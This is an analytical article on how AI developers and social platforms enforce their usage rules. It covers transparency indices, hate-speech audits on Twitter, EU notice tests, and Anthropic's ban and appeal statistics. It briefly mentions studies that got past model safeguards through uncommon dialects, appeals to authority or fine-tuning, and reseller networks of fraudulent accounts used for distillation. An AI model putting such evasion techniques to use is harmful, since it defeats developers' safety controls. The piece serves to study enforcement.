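# Are AI usage policies enforced? Auditing a developer's rules by sampling real interactions

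## AI usage policies and how developers act on violations

A usage policy is a developer's published, binding set of rules on what people may do with its AI systems. The best-known developers of large language models all have one, often called an "acceptable use policy", and users accept it along with the terms of service or the model's licence. The rules cover crimes, such as producing child sexual abuse material or malware, and many activities that are legal in most places, such as erotic chat or political campaigning.

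Users who break these rules can lose their accounts, but it is hard to find out how often this happens. Researchers have studied enforcement on social media by sampling posts, identifying those that break the rules and checking later which are still online. Chatbot conversations are private, so outsiders cannot simply repeat this method, and most of what the public knows about enforcement comes from the developers.

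### Rules for users and rules for the model

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid using its services for "academic dishonesty" and for "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". These areas include housing, employment and credit. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, whose current text the tracking site ConductAtlas dates to 12 November 2026, does not allow users to "engage in erotic chats". It also requires a qualified person to review certain recommendations, such as a diagnosis or a ranking of job applicants, before anyone relies on them. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is far shorter and prohibits, among other things, content that "tracks or monitors people without their consent".

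These clauses differ in how much of a violation shows up in the conversation. An erotic chat is visible in the text, but academic dishonesty usually isn't, because a request for an essay on *Hamlet* looks the same whether it comes from a student who will hand it in or a teacher who wants a sample. Consent and human review, if they happen, also take place outside the conversation. So for part of each policy, even someone who reads the whole exchange cannot be sure whether the user broke a rule.

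Published usage policies also do not apply equally to every customer. OpenAI grants some partners case-by-case exceptions, Anthropic may tailor its restrictions in contracts with government customers, and Google allows for exceptions on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds. An outsider who judges an interaction by the published policy may therefore record a violation where the developer has agreed to the use.

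A model behaviour policy, unlike a usage policy, sets out how the model itself should act, including which requests it should refuse. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) describes it as one way of building a usage policy into a model, but the two differ in scope. Many developers, for example, train their models to be polite but do not forbid users to generate something rude. Anthropic writes that meeting one of its automatic blocks "does not by itself indicate a violation". Some of those blocks cover routine professional work that could also be used to cause harm, and security researchers and life scientists can apply to have them adjusted. So a refusal does not prove that the user broke a rule, and, as the *Hamlet* essay shows, an answer does not prove that the user complied.

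### What developers have disclosed

Klyman's study, the usual baseline, covers the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024. Klyman read them line by line and listed 127 distinct categories of use that at least one of them prohibited. The policies varied widely. Anthropic's named 69 of the categories, OpenAI's named 46, and that of the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates named six. All 30 prohibited illegal content. More policies explicitly banned misinformation or disinformation (26) than child sexual abuse material or other harm to children (21).

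A developer that prohibits many uses does not necessarily enforce its rules strictly. Developers that release their model's weights, so that anyone can download and run it, prohibited slightly more uses on average than developers that keep their models on their own servers (24.5 against 20). But developers that release weights often cannot see what people do with the downloaded copies. Klyman suggests that this may partly explain their longer lists, since a prohibition is less of a burden when nobody expects the developer to enforce it.

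Klyman had little to report about enforcement itself and relied on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a recurring study in which researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers on how much they disclose. In the 2023 edition, 3 of 10 developers disclosed how they enforced their policy and 2 of 10 gave users any justification when they enforced it, according to a blog post Klyman published under the same title as the paper. The 2024 edition covered 14 developers, of which 10 disclosed some high-level details about enforcement, 8 disclosed whether users could appeal, and 7 disclosed whether users received a justification.

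In one of the 2024 disclosures, Google stated that it had taken no enforcement actions under its generative AI policy. It presumably meant penalties against users, not refusals by the model, but the statement is still hard to interpret. Google might have found no violations, found some and not acted on them, or not looked very hard. It later rewrote the policy in simpler language and announced in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that the rewrite did not change how it enforced the rules. Klyman suspects that some developers' policies serve as public relations, because publishing a policy costs nothing if the company does not invest in applying it.

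The latest edition of the index has separate criteria for the process of enforcement and for its frequency. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 criteria, five of which concern the usage policy:

- who may use the model
- which uses the developer allows, restricts or prohibits
- what methods the developer uses to enforce the policy
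- whether it discloses statistics on enforcement
- whether the rules differ by region

Every company earned the points for stating its rules on users and uses. Only Anthropic earned all five. Meta earned two, which must be those same two, so it received nothing for enforcement. OpenAI earned three, and on enforcement it disclosed less than the year before. In 2024 it had pointed to a document on its GPT-4 model that described reviewers, automated detection, warnings, suspensions and bans. The equivalent document for its o3 model offered little more than the remark that the model can refuse to call the image generator. (OpenAI has since put a fuller account on its website.)

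Companies averaged 69% on the five usage-policy criteria, well above their average of about 41 out of 100 on the whole index. Much of that credit is for publishing the rules. The criterion on statistics is modest, since companies can meet it without reporting what share of violations they acted on. Wan and colleagues dropped the earlier criteria on justification and appeals to make room for the new ones, so this part of the index is hard to compare with previous years. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), a later survey of 13 organisations, found uneven progress in what they make public about the effects of their models, at a time when developers share more information privately.

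### From refusal to ban

A developer can apply a rule at several points. Before anyone uses the model, the developer can remove forbidden material from the training data and then train the model to decline certain requests. Klyman quotes OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which describes doing both. During use, separate programs called classifiers can check the user's request or the model's reply and block it if it looks forbidden. Klyman cites studies in which researchers got past these safeguards by writing in uncommon dialects, appealing to authority, or giving the model further training through the developer's own interface.

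Requests that aren't blocked may still be flagged later. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. OpenAI also acts on reports from users. Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes automated scanning of usage of the Gemini API, which software developers use to build on Google's models. Google keeps the requests, their context and the replies for 55 days for this purpose. For Google Cloud's business models "not designated as 'Google Frontier Models' or 'Advanced AI'", the classifiers run first, and Google may log a customer's prompts if they detect something suspicious. A violation that the classifiers miss may therefore leave no record to check.

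Human reviewers see a small part of the traffic, and only after software has assessed it. Google may send a Gemini API project to human reviewers if the project "consistently exhibits suspicious activity", and the reviewers then confirm or correct the software's decision. A single forbidden request may never reach a person, even if the software flags it correctly.

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI escalate penalties in similar ways. According to the help page for Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, users receive a notice once Google has confirmed a violation, and repeated violations may lead to restrictions on the product or the whole Google account. Anthropic warns users when it believes their prompts violate its policy. It ties warnings for API customers to thresholds across the entire account, so a business with one abusive user among thousands may well receive no warning. After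 a warning, Anthropic may slow down, limit, suspend or terminate access. OpenAI can also restrict a single custom chatbot that the user has published, or stop the user from sharing a piece of content, without restricting the account. It considers how severe the violation is and whether the user has committed it before. This is a reasonable way to treat customers, but it means that many confirmed violations lead to only a notice or no action at all.

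Anthropic bans accounts for repeated violations of its usage policy, but also for signing up from a country it does not serve and for other breaches of its terms. A total of banned accounts can therefore include accounts banned for reasons other than misuse.

Users can appeal at all three companies. For the second half of 2025, Anthropic reported about 52,000 appeals and 1,700 overturned bans. OpenAI and Anthropic both report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. Anthropic sent it 5,005 pieces of content in the same six months, and also promises to report situations where a child may be at imminent risk of abuse.

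Outsiders can see only part of this enforcement. Anyone with an account can send requests and watch for refusals and blocks, but they can't always tell whether a refusal came from the model's training or a separate filter. Users who are warned, suspended or banned know about it but may not tell anyone else. If a public chatbot disappears, anyone who had noted its address can tell. Companies keep automated flags and human reviews internal, and at most publish totals for appeals and reports to the authorities. Violations that led to no action are the hardest to observe from outside, and without counting them nobody can say how often the rules are enforced.

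### Four rates, and why bans are not one of them

The *violation prevalence* is the share of all interactions that break a rule, where an interaction is one exchange or conversation with a user. If a chatbot has 100,000 interactions in a month and 1,000 of them break a rule, the violation prevalence is 1%.

The model refuses 120 of those 1,000 requests. Another 80 lead the developer to warn or ban the user. The remaining 800 have no consequence of any kind. The *enforcement rate* is the share of rule-breaking interactions that drew some action from the developer, with refusals included:

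(120 + 80) / 1,000 = 20%

In the same month the model also refuses 100 harmless requests. Each of these is a *wrongful enforcement*, an action against something that broke no rule. Wrongful enforcements make up a third of the 300 actions taken, but affect only about one in a thousand of the 99,000 harmless interactions. A published error rate therefore means little unless the developer states what it divided by. The number of successful appeals can't replace either rate, because many people who get a mistaken refusal will just rephrase the request or give up.

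The fourth measure is the *persistence rate*, the share of rule-breaking accounts, posts or public chatbots still available after a stated time. If the 1,000 violations came from 400 accounts, and the developer banned 40 while the other 360 are still open three months later, the persistence rate at three months is 90%. The measure suits social media, where a forbidden post stays up until someone removes it. It is less useful for private conversations, which leave nothing public to take down.

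If every number in this example were a thousand times larger, closer to the size of a popular service, the developer could announce 40,000 bans in a single month. The enforcement rate would still be 20%, and 800,000 rule-breaking interactions would have drawn no response. A ban count can make enforcement look stronger than it is because it grows with the number of users, even if the developer gets no better at catching violations. It can also hide effective enforcement. A company that never banned anyone but whose model refused 950 of every 1,000 forbidden requests would have an enforcement rate of 95%.

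An enforcement rate should be reported with a figure for wrongful enforcement, because a model that refused every request would reach 100% and be useless. Developers know how many accounts they have banned, and some publish the number. Turning that number into an enforcement rate also requires an estimate of how many interactions broke a rule, including those the developer's systems did not detect.

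## How audits of hate-speech rules on social media were done

When a platform's posts are public, outsiders can count the violations that the company missed. Hardly anyone has done this with a random sample of posts, because it takes a lot of data and reading. Campaign groups and the European Commission have mostly used the notice test, which takes less work. Auditors pick out posts that break a rule, report them to the company and count how many later disappear.

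### One day of Twitter

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) is the largest audit based on random sampling. The researchers sampled from an archive of all 375 million public tweets posted on Twitter (now X) during 24 hours in September 2022. This gave them a sampling frame (a complete list to sample from), which few researchers have had. Most earlier studies of deleted tweets or suspended users relied on narrow groups of accounts that the researchers could access.

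The researchers excluded retweets and drew two samples in each of eight languages. One was a random sample of 30,000 tweets, which represents what people posted. The other was a sample of 15,000 tweets, weighted towards those that collected the most likes, replies and shares in their first ten minutes, which comes closer to what people saw. The researchers also drew matching samples from the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya, bringing the total to 540,000 tweets. The country samples are less reliable because only about a quarter of users give a location that can be mapped. The eight languages account for just over half of all original tweets and do not include Japanese, the second most common language on the platform.

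Thirty-six annotators, three for each language or country, then labelled the tweets. All were native or near-native speakers, and each marked every tweet they read as hateful, offensive or neutral. Under the definition of hate, which followed Twitter's policy that month, a tweet was hateful if it attacked people, or promoted violence against them, because of their race, religion, gender or another protected characteristic. A tweet that only swore at someone was offensive, and the hate policy allowed it. The researchers were therefore testing Twitter against its own rule rather than a stricter one of theirs.

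The annotators' majority vote decided each label, and Tonneau reviewed every tweet that at least one annotator had called hateful. Agreement among annotators was moderate (0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), which matters because hateful tweets are so rare. The annotators also marked scams and adult content in 300,000 of the tweets so the researchers could compare enforcement across rules.

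In February 2023, five months after the tweets appeared, the researchers looked up every tweet and its author through Twitter's Compliance API, which shows whether a tweet is still available. They counted a tweet as removed if Twitter had suspended the account or the tweet no longer existed. They did not count tweets that were unavailable because users had closed their accounts or made them private.

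Hateful tweets were rare, averaging 0.29% of tweets across the eight languages, from 0.11% in Portuguese to 0.60% in French. That amounts to about 225,000 hateful tweets a day in the eight languages together. The random language samples contained only 706 hateful tweets out of 240,000, and most of the audit's findings about enforcement are based on those 706.

After five months, 144 of the 706 tweets (20.4%) were gone. Twitter had suspended the accounts that posted 61 of them (8.6% of the 706). The other 83 had disappeared from accounts that were still open, and the interface does not show why.

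### Why the neutral tweets matter

Tweets that users deleted themselves look the same in the data as tweets that moderators removed, so the 20.4% is an upper limit on the share that Twitter removed. Twitter certainly carried out the suspensions, but it may have suspended an account for something other than the hateful tweet, such as spam, and a suspension takes down all of the account's tweets.

To estimate how much of the 20.4% was related to hate, Tonneau and colleagues checked how many other tweets had disappeared over the same five months. After adjusting for language and tweet features such as whether it was a reply, they found that hateful tweets were 2.6 percentage points more likely to have disappeared than other tweets (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 5.6). If hateful tweets had disappeared at the same rate as comparable tweets, about 18% of them would still have gone. In a second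 model, which used a third of the random sample and treated scams and adult content as separate categories, the difference between hateful and neutral tweets fell to 0.2 points.

A fifth of the hate speech on Twitter disappeared, but this comparison suggests that most of that loss was ordinary turnover rather than removal by moderators.

The comparison assumes that people delete their own hateful tweets about as often as their other tweets, which outsiders can't check. The 2.6 points understate how much Twitter removed if people delete their hateful tweets less often than their others, and overstate it if they delete them more often.

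Other rules appeared to be better enforced. In the second model, scams were 29 percentage points more likely to be gone than neutral tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely. Of the 147 scams, 83 had disappeared, nearly all because Twitter had suspended the account. The gap for scams is fairly reliable, since it was also large in the country samples, at 26 points. However, annotators agreed poorly on what a scam is, and the gap falls to 10 points if one annotator's flag is enough to count a tweet as a scam. The figure for adult content is less reliable. Turkish tweets made up 395 of the 635 adult tweets that vanished, and in the country samples adult content was no more likely to disappear than neutral tweets.

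Twitter probably did respond to hate speech, but weakly. It suspended 8.4% of the users who had posted a hateful tweet and 8.2% of those who had not. However, it suspended 27% of all the Arabic-language users in the sample, which raises the second figure. Without Arabic, the rates are 8.0% and 5.6%. Tonneau and colleagues also accounted for what else each user had posted that day. They found that users with a hateful tweet had odds of suspension 1.7 times those of users with a neutral one. For users with a scam or adult tweet, the odds were 4.6 times as high.

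More severe tweets were not noticeably more likely to be gone. Of the 60 tweets that threatened or called for violence, 12 were gone (20%), the same share as for milder hate. One that stayed up called for the eradication of indigenous people. With only 60 such tweets, though, the researchers could easily have missed a difference smaller than about 15 points. Tweets that all three annotators had marked as hateful were no more likely to be gone than tweets that only one had marked. In the weighted language sample, the hateful tweets with the most early engagement were, if anything, the least likely to disappear. A law obliged platforms to remove German hate speech, but only 16% of it was gone.

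### What one check after five months can miss

The archive collects each tweet about ten minutes after posting, so it lacks anything Twitter's filters removed sooner. Tonneau and colleagues searched the whole archive for nine phrases that call for killing a protected group and found 90 matches, of which five were genuine calls for violence. The filters therefore missed some of these tweets, but nobody outside Twitter knows what share they caught, because only Twitter could know how many users tried to post. The missing tweets are probably a small gap in an audit of a social network, but the same delay would leave a very large gap in an audit of a chatbot, because a chatbot refuses immediately.

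Elon Musk bought Twitter during the five months, in late October 2022, about a month after the tweets appeared. The new management cut moderation staff and let some suspended users back. The researchers found 31 reinstated users in their data, none with a hateful tweet in the sample. They argue that most enforcement happens in the first weeks, so the old team is mainly responsible for the result. This is plausible, but they checked the tweets only once. A second check at the end of October would have largely settled the question.

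A single day might not be typical, and there are few other estimates to compare it with. Jiménez-Durán (2021), in *The Economics of Content Moderation*, took a random sample of 10,000 tweets in August 2020. Within a month, Twitter had acted against 3.6% of the tweets that a majority of annotators called hateful, and 9.1% of those that all annotators called hateful. Both rates are lower than 20.4%, as one would expect after a shorter wait. But fewer than 100 of the 10,000 tweets were hateful, so a single removal shifts these rates by more than a percentage point. Tonneau and colleagues cite leaked documents indicating that Facebook removed about 5% of hateful content in 2021.

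The annotators judged only the text, so the results do not cover images or video. The researchers also could not see whether Twitter had made a tweet harder to find, which its policy listed as a possible sanction. They had no view counts, so they checked whether violent hate attracted less engagement than comparable tweets, and it did not. This is a weak test because they measured engagement over the first ten minutes, before a human moderator would usually have reviewed the tweet.

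A persistence rate of about 80% does not mean an enforcement rate of 20%, because Twitter did not remove all of the missing tweets and may have sanctioned users for some of the remaining ones in ways outsiders could not see.

### Whether Twitter could have done more

Tonneau and colleagues argue that hate speech stayed up because of how the company spent its money, not because the technology fell short. Software could not moderate alone, since the classifiers they tried either flagged masses of harmless tweets or missed much of the hate. GPT-5.1, a 2025 model from OpenAI, found most of the hateful tweets but flagged far more harmless ones. Human moderators could still start with the tweets the classifiers scored highest, because the top 3.2% contained about half of the hateful ones.

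The researchers simulated such a queue, with three moderators reading each tweet. With the staff Twitter reported in 2023, the queue would have prevented about a quarter of the engagement with hateful tweets, on average across six languages. Preventing 80% of that engagement in English would cost around 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue, while fines under Britain's Online Safety Act can reach 10% of turnover.

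The simulation assumes that moderators get to a tweet quickly and always judge it correctly. It also prioritises the most-viewed tweets, which is sensible for reducing harm but is not the same as applying a rule to everyone. Having moderators review 80% of all hateful tweets in the eight languages, including those that hardly anyone sees, would cost 16.6% of revenue. Better classifiers would lower that figure. On the evidence so far, Twitter could have afforded to protect most readers from most hate speech, but enforcing the rule evenly would have been expensive.

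### Notice tests

In a notice test, researchers report violations to a company and check whether it removes them, so a failure to act can't be explained by the company not having found them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online hate, ran a well-known one at the end of August 2023. According to CCDH's *X Content Moderation Failure* (2023), researchers collected 300 posts that clearly broke X's rules, three from each of 100 accounts, and reported them through the ordinary reporting tools. A week later, 259 of the posts (86%) and 90 of the accounts were still up. The posts are not independent, because suspending an account takes down all three of its posts at once. The ten missing accounts could therefore explain 30 of the 41 missing posts.

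Five days after CCDH published the results, and after newspapers had covered them, its *After Facing Public Blowback, X Continues Content Moderation Failure* (2023) reported that 98 of the posts were still online. Because of that coverage, only the 86% describes what X did about an ordinary user's report. An auditor who wants to check the posts again after several months has to keep the list private until then.

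The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that fights antisemitism, chose its posts more systematically. For ADL's *Twitter’s Failure to Enforce Its Policy Against Antisemitism*, researchers took 1% of all tweets on two days a week for nine weeks in early 2022 and ran them through a classifier. Two experts had to agree that a tweet was antisemitic, and debatable cases were excluded. The researchers reported the remaining 225 tweets to Twitter, which removed 11 as a result. By late May another 48 had gone, 29 of them from suspended accounts, and 166 were still up. Twitter's removal rate was therefore 5% if none of the 48 are attributed to Twitter and 26% if all of them are. ADL had no comparison group to narrow this range.

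The longest series of notice tests comes from the European Union. In 2016 the European Commission and several platforms agreed on a code of conduct on illegal hate speech, and organisations across the EU have since tested it by reporting posts for some weeks at a time. In the seventh round, in spring 2022, 36 organisations sent 3,634 notices. The European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022) gives an overall removal rate of 63.6%, with YouTube at 90.4% and Twitter at 45.4%. The Commission says the figures are not meant to be statistically representative. Each organisation reports what it finds in its own field, and the totals vary with which organisations take part.

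In these rounds the organisations judged posts by national criminal law, not the platform's own policy. This may be one reason Twitter did so much better here than in ADL's test of the same spring, since much of what ADL reported is legal in the United States. Severity also seemed to matter more than in the random sample. Platforms removed 69.6% of content calling for murder or violence, compared with 59.1% of defamatory words and pictures.

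Whether a platform removes a post can also depend on who reports it. Some organisations are "trusted flaggers" and can report through a special channel. In 2022, removal rates for that channel and the ordinary one differed by 25.4 percentage points. The posts reported through the two channels were not comparable, because organisations often used the special channel for a second attempt after an ordinary report had led to nothing. The Commission nevertheless read the gap as a sign that platforms treat ordinary users worse.

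The latest round, held in November and December 2025 under a revised code, makes this less clear. The European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) warns that the results are not comparable with earlier ones. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct* (2026) gives the totals as 3,356 notices and a removal rate of 60.6%. The International Network Against Cyber Hate (INACH, 2026), which coordinated the reporting, found that Facebook removed 60% of what INACH members reported as ordinary users but only 35% of what they sent through the partner channel, the opposite of the 2022 pattern at Meta. Yet in 2025 monitoring by digiQ, a Slovak member of the network, over 85% of its reports through expert channels succeeded. The Commission noted that reporters had often used the wrong channel, which may partly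 explain the conflicting results.

The revised exercise mainly tests how quickly platforms review notices, and they have promised to review at least half within 24 hours. Content can still stay up after a quick review. INACH's *digiQ's 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report* found that TikTok took a median of half an hour to assess an ordinary user's notice, after which nearly 80% of the content stayed up. Similarly, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported that in October 2026 Ofcom, the British regulator, acknowledged that X was responding faster but remained concerned about how well the platform deals with illegal hate and terrorist content.

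The auditor's country can also affect whether a post appears to have been removed. INACH found that X often blocked a reported post in one country and left it visible everywhere else, mostly in cases from Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands. Meta often made content less visible instead of deleting it.

*The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech* (Michalon, 2025) describes long-standing doubts about these tests among the organisations that do the reporting. The design remains popular, probably because anyone with an account can use it. In August 2026, *TikTok Beats Instagram and X at Removing Reported Antisemitic Content* (Tech Times UK, 2026) covered a new test of 324 posts by the campaign group StopAntisemitism. TikTok acted on 48% of the posts reported to it.

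### Reporting a random half

Nobody knows how many posts in an ordinary notice test would have disappeared without the report. Jiménez-Durán pointed out that these tests lack a control group, and ran an experiment with one.

Over two months, Jiménez-Durán collected 6,000 tweets, each from a different user. Nearly all contained slurs about disability, and the rest denied the Holocaust. A pilot with other slurs had produced too many false positives, because minorities often use those words about themselves. Jiménez-Durán randomly chose half of the tweets and reported each one for hateful conduct the day after it appeared. Any later difference between the reported and unreported tweets, beyond what chance would produce, must come from the reports.

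Reporting tweets raised the share that were gone within three weeks from roughly 2.1% to 3.5%, an increase of 1.4 percentage points, or 66% in relative terms. It had no measurable effect on whether Twitter suspended users or hid them from searches and replies.

Twitter also took action that outsiders could not see. For 6.6% of the accounts that Jiménez-Durán reported, Twitter replied that it had found a violation, but no sanction was visible. It may have temporarily locked the accounts, for example. There were about 200 such accounts, nearly twice the number of reported tweets that disappeared, and the true number is probably higher because Twitter did not always reply to reports. An audit that checks only for missing tweets, like the one by Tonneau and colleagues, would miss all of these cases.

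The experiment measures the effect of reporting a tweet, not how well Twitter enforced its policy overall. Jiménez-Durán found the tweets by searching for particular words, and some were replies among friends that a moderator might reasonably leave alone.

Across these audits, the share of posts that were gone when the auditors checked ranges from about 2% to over 60%. Much of this variation probably comes from how the auditors chose the posts, whether they reported them and how long they waited.

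| Audit | Posts | Reported by the auditors? | Gone at the check | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tonneau and colleagues | 706 hateful tweets from random samples | No | 20.4% after five months | Other tweets from the same day |
| Jiménez-Durán | 6,000 tweets with slurs or Holocaust denial | A random half | About 3.5% if reported, 2.1% if not, after three weeks | The unreported half |
| CCDH | 300 posts from 100 accounts | Yes | 14% after a week | None |
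| ADL | 225 clearly antisemitic tweets | Yes | 26% after one to three months | None |
| European Commission, 2022 round | 3,634 notices about illegal hate speech | Yes | 63.6% | None |

### The platforms' objections

X disputed CCDH's findings before they were published. Axios' *Watchdog accuses X again of not moderating hate speech* quotes the company accusing the group of "false claims", including "misrepresenting" how many people had seen the posts. X had already sued CCDH over earlier research. X's policy at the time, "Freedom of Speech, not Freedom of Reach", was to make some posts harder to find instead of deleting them. Under that policy, X may already have acted on a post that is still online.

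The point about views has some merit, because a count of posts gives the same weight to a post that few people see as to one that many see. In the random samples of Tonneau and colleagues, two thirds of the hateful tweets got no engagement in the first ten minutes, and 11% of the hateful tweets attracted 80% of the total engagement. But if a platform concentrated on the posts that many people see, those should disappear more often, and the same researchers found no sign of that. Their tweets date from before X adopted the policy, so they cannot show whether it works, and no one else can tell without data from the company. ADL's *Twitter Not Enforcing Its Policies on Antisemitic Content*, a follow-up test from the winter of 2022–23, found that Twitter had removed or otherwise sanctioned 28% of 292 reported tweets, and that there was no way to verify whether it had reduced the reach of the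 others. Twitter was about to end the free data access that such tests relied on.

Platforms also disagree with auditors about what breaks the rules. After the first test, Twitter told ADL that it acted only on tweets with repeated hateful comments, not on tweets with just one. The definition that Tonneau and colleagues gave their annotators, taken from the published policy, sets no such threshold. If moderators applied the threshold to everyone, some tweets that the annotators counted as missed violations did not break the rule Twitter was using. Auditors can still hold a company to its published policy, but a low enforcement rate may reflect a narrower unwritten rule as well as careless moderation.

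The EU exercise shows roughly how much such disputes can affect the measured removal rate. In the 2022 round, Facebook removed 69.1% of the reported content and, according to the European Commission, disagreed with the reporting organisation in 15.5% of cases. If Facebook left up everything it disputed, it removed about 82% of the content it agreed was a violation.

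## The view that company records show enforcement

X answered its critics by citing data that only it could see, such as how many people had viewed a post. AI developers can argue this more strongly because their users' conversations are private. On this view, the developer already holds the best evidence about enforcement, and outsiders should press it to publish more of that evidence instead of trying to gather their own.

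### What only the developer can see

Much of the enforcement on a chatbot happens while the user waits for a reply. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes classifiers that check conversations as they happen. These are versions of Claude, Anthropic's model, prompted or trained to detect particular kinds of violation, and several can run at once. A developer can count every request its filters stop, which the outside auditors of Twitter could not do.

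Some violations don't show up in any single conversation. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes how resellers get around this with networks of fraudulent accounts. Their customers include AI laboratories that train their own models on Claude's answers, a practice known as distillation. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with unrelated traffic from other customers. Someone who read a thousand of those conversations at random might find nothing wrong. Anthropic can compare the accounts, so it has a chance of spotting the network.

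Totals also intrude very little on users' privacy. A developer can announce that it banned a million accounts without revealing what anyone typed, whereas an outside audit of conversations requires a person or software to read them. And companies are not always free to say what they like about enforcement. Anthropic described its enforcement in its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, and American law lets investors sue over false statements in such documents.

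For these reasons, the developer's records are the natural place to start. How much they show depends on what the developer counts and which counts it publishes.

### Anthropic's ban figures

Anthropic publishes a count of banned accounts every six months on its Transparency Hub, a set of web pages about its safety practices. The count was 1.1 million for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and 690,000 for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). It rose to 1.45 million for the second half of 2025. For the first half of 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million.

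| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The latest total is nearly eight times the one before it, and Anthropic gives no reason for the jump. An earlier change in how Anthropic describes what it counts can't explain it. The first two reports mentioned only violations of the usage policy. The report for late 2025 added breaches of the consumer terms, the commercial terms and the policy on supported regions, but the total for that period was still 1.45 million.

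Growth probably explains much of the rise in bans. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026), Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about $17 billion of it in the third quarter. The first two quarters therefore averaged roughly $8.1 billion each, nearly six times the $1.4 billion of the third quarter of 2025. Revenue is a poor measure of the number of accounts, since a few large business customers can raise it a lot. Still, a company growing this fast would ban many more accounts even if it were no stricter than before.

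Fraudulent accounts may explain much of the rest. A reseller with 20,000 accounts can add 20,000 to the total, and Anthropic reports that when it bans one of these accounts, a new one replaces it, so the same few people can be counted many times. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* describes a thriving grey market in such accounts, driven by free credits for new customers and demand from countries that Anthropic doesn't serve. Okta has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells software that guards against fraudulent sign-ups. The two resellers whose user numbers it found had fewer than 1,000 users each. It also notes that Anthropic announced identity checks for some new accounts in April 2026. Those checks could have raised the number of bans by exposing false accounts, or lowered it by preventing them from being opened.

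The cause of the jump is still unclear. Anthropic could largely settle the question by splitting the 11.4 million total into misuse, fraud and regional breaches. Until it does, the total may be a better measure of who tries to get an account than of what people do with Claude.

The earlier totals are also hard to interpret. Bans fell by 37% between late 2024 and early 2025. Users may have behaved better, Anthropic may have become more lenient, or one large spam operation may have given up. The reports don't estimate how many accounts broke the rules, so readers can't tell which of these explains the drop.

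### What the appeals show

The success rate of appeals doesn't show how many of Anthropic's bans were mistaken, because few banned people appealed. In late 2025 fewer than 4% of them did, and 3.3% of those appeals succeeded. If only the overturned bans were mistaken, Anthropic made 1,700 mistakes in those six months. If it was wrong about people who didn't appeal as often as about those who did, it made about 47,000.

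For early 2026, the same calculation gives between 42,000 and about 1.2 million wrongful bans. The true number may be nearer the lower figure, because a legitimate user has more reason to appeal than a reseller who can open another account. However, some people banned by mistake will have moved to a competitor without appealing. Anthropic also decides the appeals itself. If it misreads its own policy when it bans someone, it may misread it again on appeal, and the mistake will then not appear in the figures.

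The share of appeals that succeeded tripled between the last two periods. Anthropic may have banned more carelessly as the numbers grew, or reviewed appeals more generously. Either way, bans rose eightfold while the number reversed rose about 25-fold, so the increase in bans does not simply mean eight times as much good enforcement. The appeals also cover only bans, not mistaken refusals.

### Child-safety reports and threat reports

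OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives no total for banned accounts, but it lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children for the first half of 2026. Anthropic made 15,079 such reports in the same period. These counts have some advantages over bans because they concern one kind of violation and one kind of response, and an outside body receives every report. American law also requires companies to report child sexual abuse material once they know of it, but not to search for it, so the totals depend on how hard each company looks.

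Anthropic's figures show this dependence. It reported 421 pieces of content in late 2024, 613 in early 2025 and 5,005 in late 2025. Its explanation of the first two figures mentions only hash-matching. Its explanation of the third also mentions classifiers, which can recognise images not yet in any database. Part of the eightfold rise may therefore reflect better detection, and nobody outside the company can tell how much. Even in 2026, when Anthropic began to break the total down, 84% of its reports came from hash-matching and only 193 concerned matters such as grooming, trafficking or a child at imminent risk. The count mostly reflects uploads of known images, which are the easiest violations to detect.

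OpenAI files about eight times as many reports as Anthropic, but it also has a much larger consumer service, so the ratio doesn't measure how well each company enforces its rules or how badly its users behave.

Both companies also publish threat reports about particular people or groups they caught misusing their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from suspected state-sponsored hacking to a network of fake dating apps designed to defraud users. OpenAI has published similar reports since February 2024. These reports contain far more detail than any total, and other developers can use them to look for the same patterns on their own services. But they don't show how often enforcement happens, because they include only cases the company caught and acted on. Anthropic also writes that its cases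 "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it has found.

### What the European reports cover

The EU's Digital Services Act requires many online services to publish regular reports on content moderation, using a common template. Companies must sort their actions by type of violation, detection method and restriction imposed. This makes the European reports more detailed than anything on the companies' ordinary transparency pages, but they cover less of the business.

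OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists five services: ChatGPT, its search function, the catalogue of custom chatbots known as GPTs, the forum for software developers, and the first version of the video generator Sora. The list does not include the API, which other businesses use to build products on OpenAI's models. The figures cover EU users in 2025.

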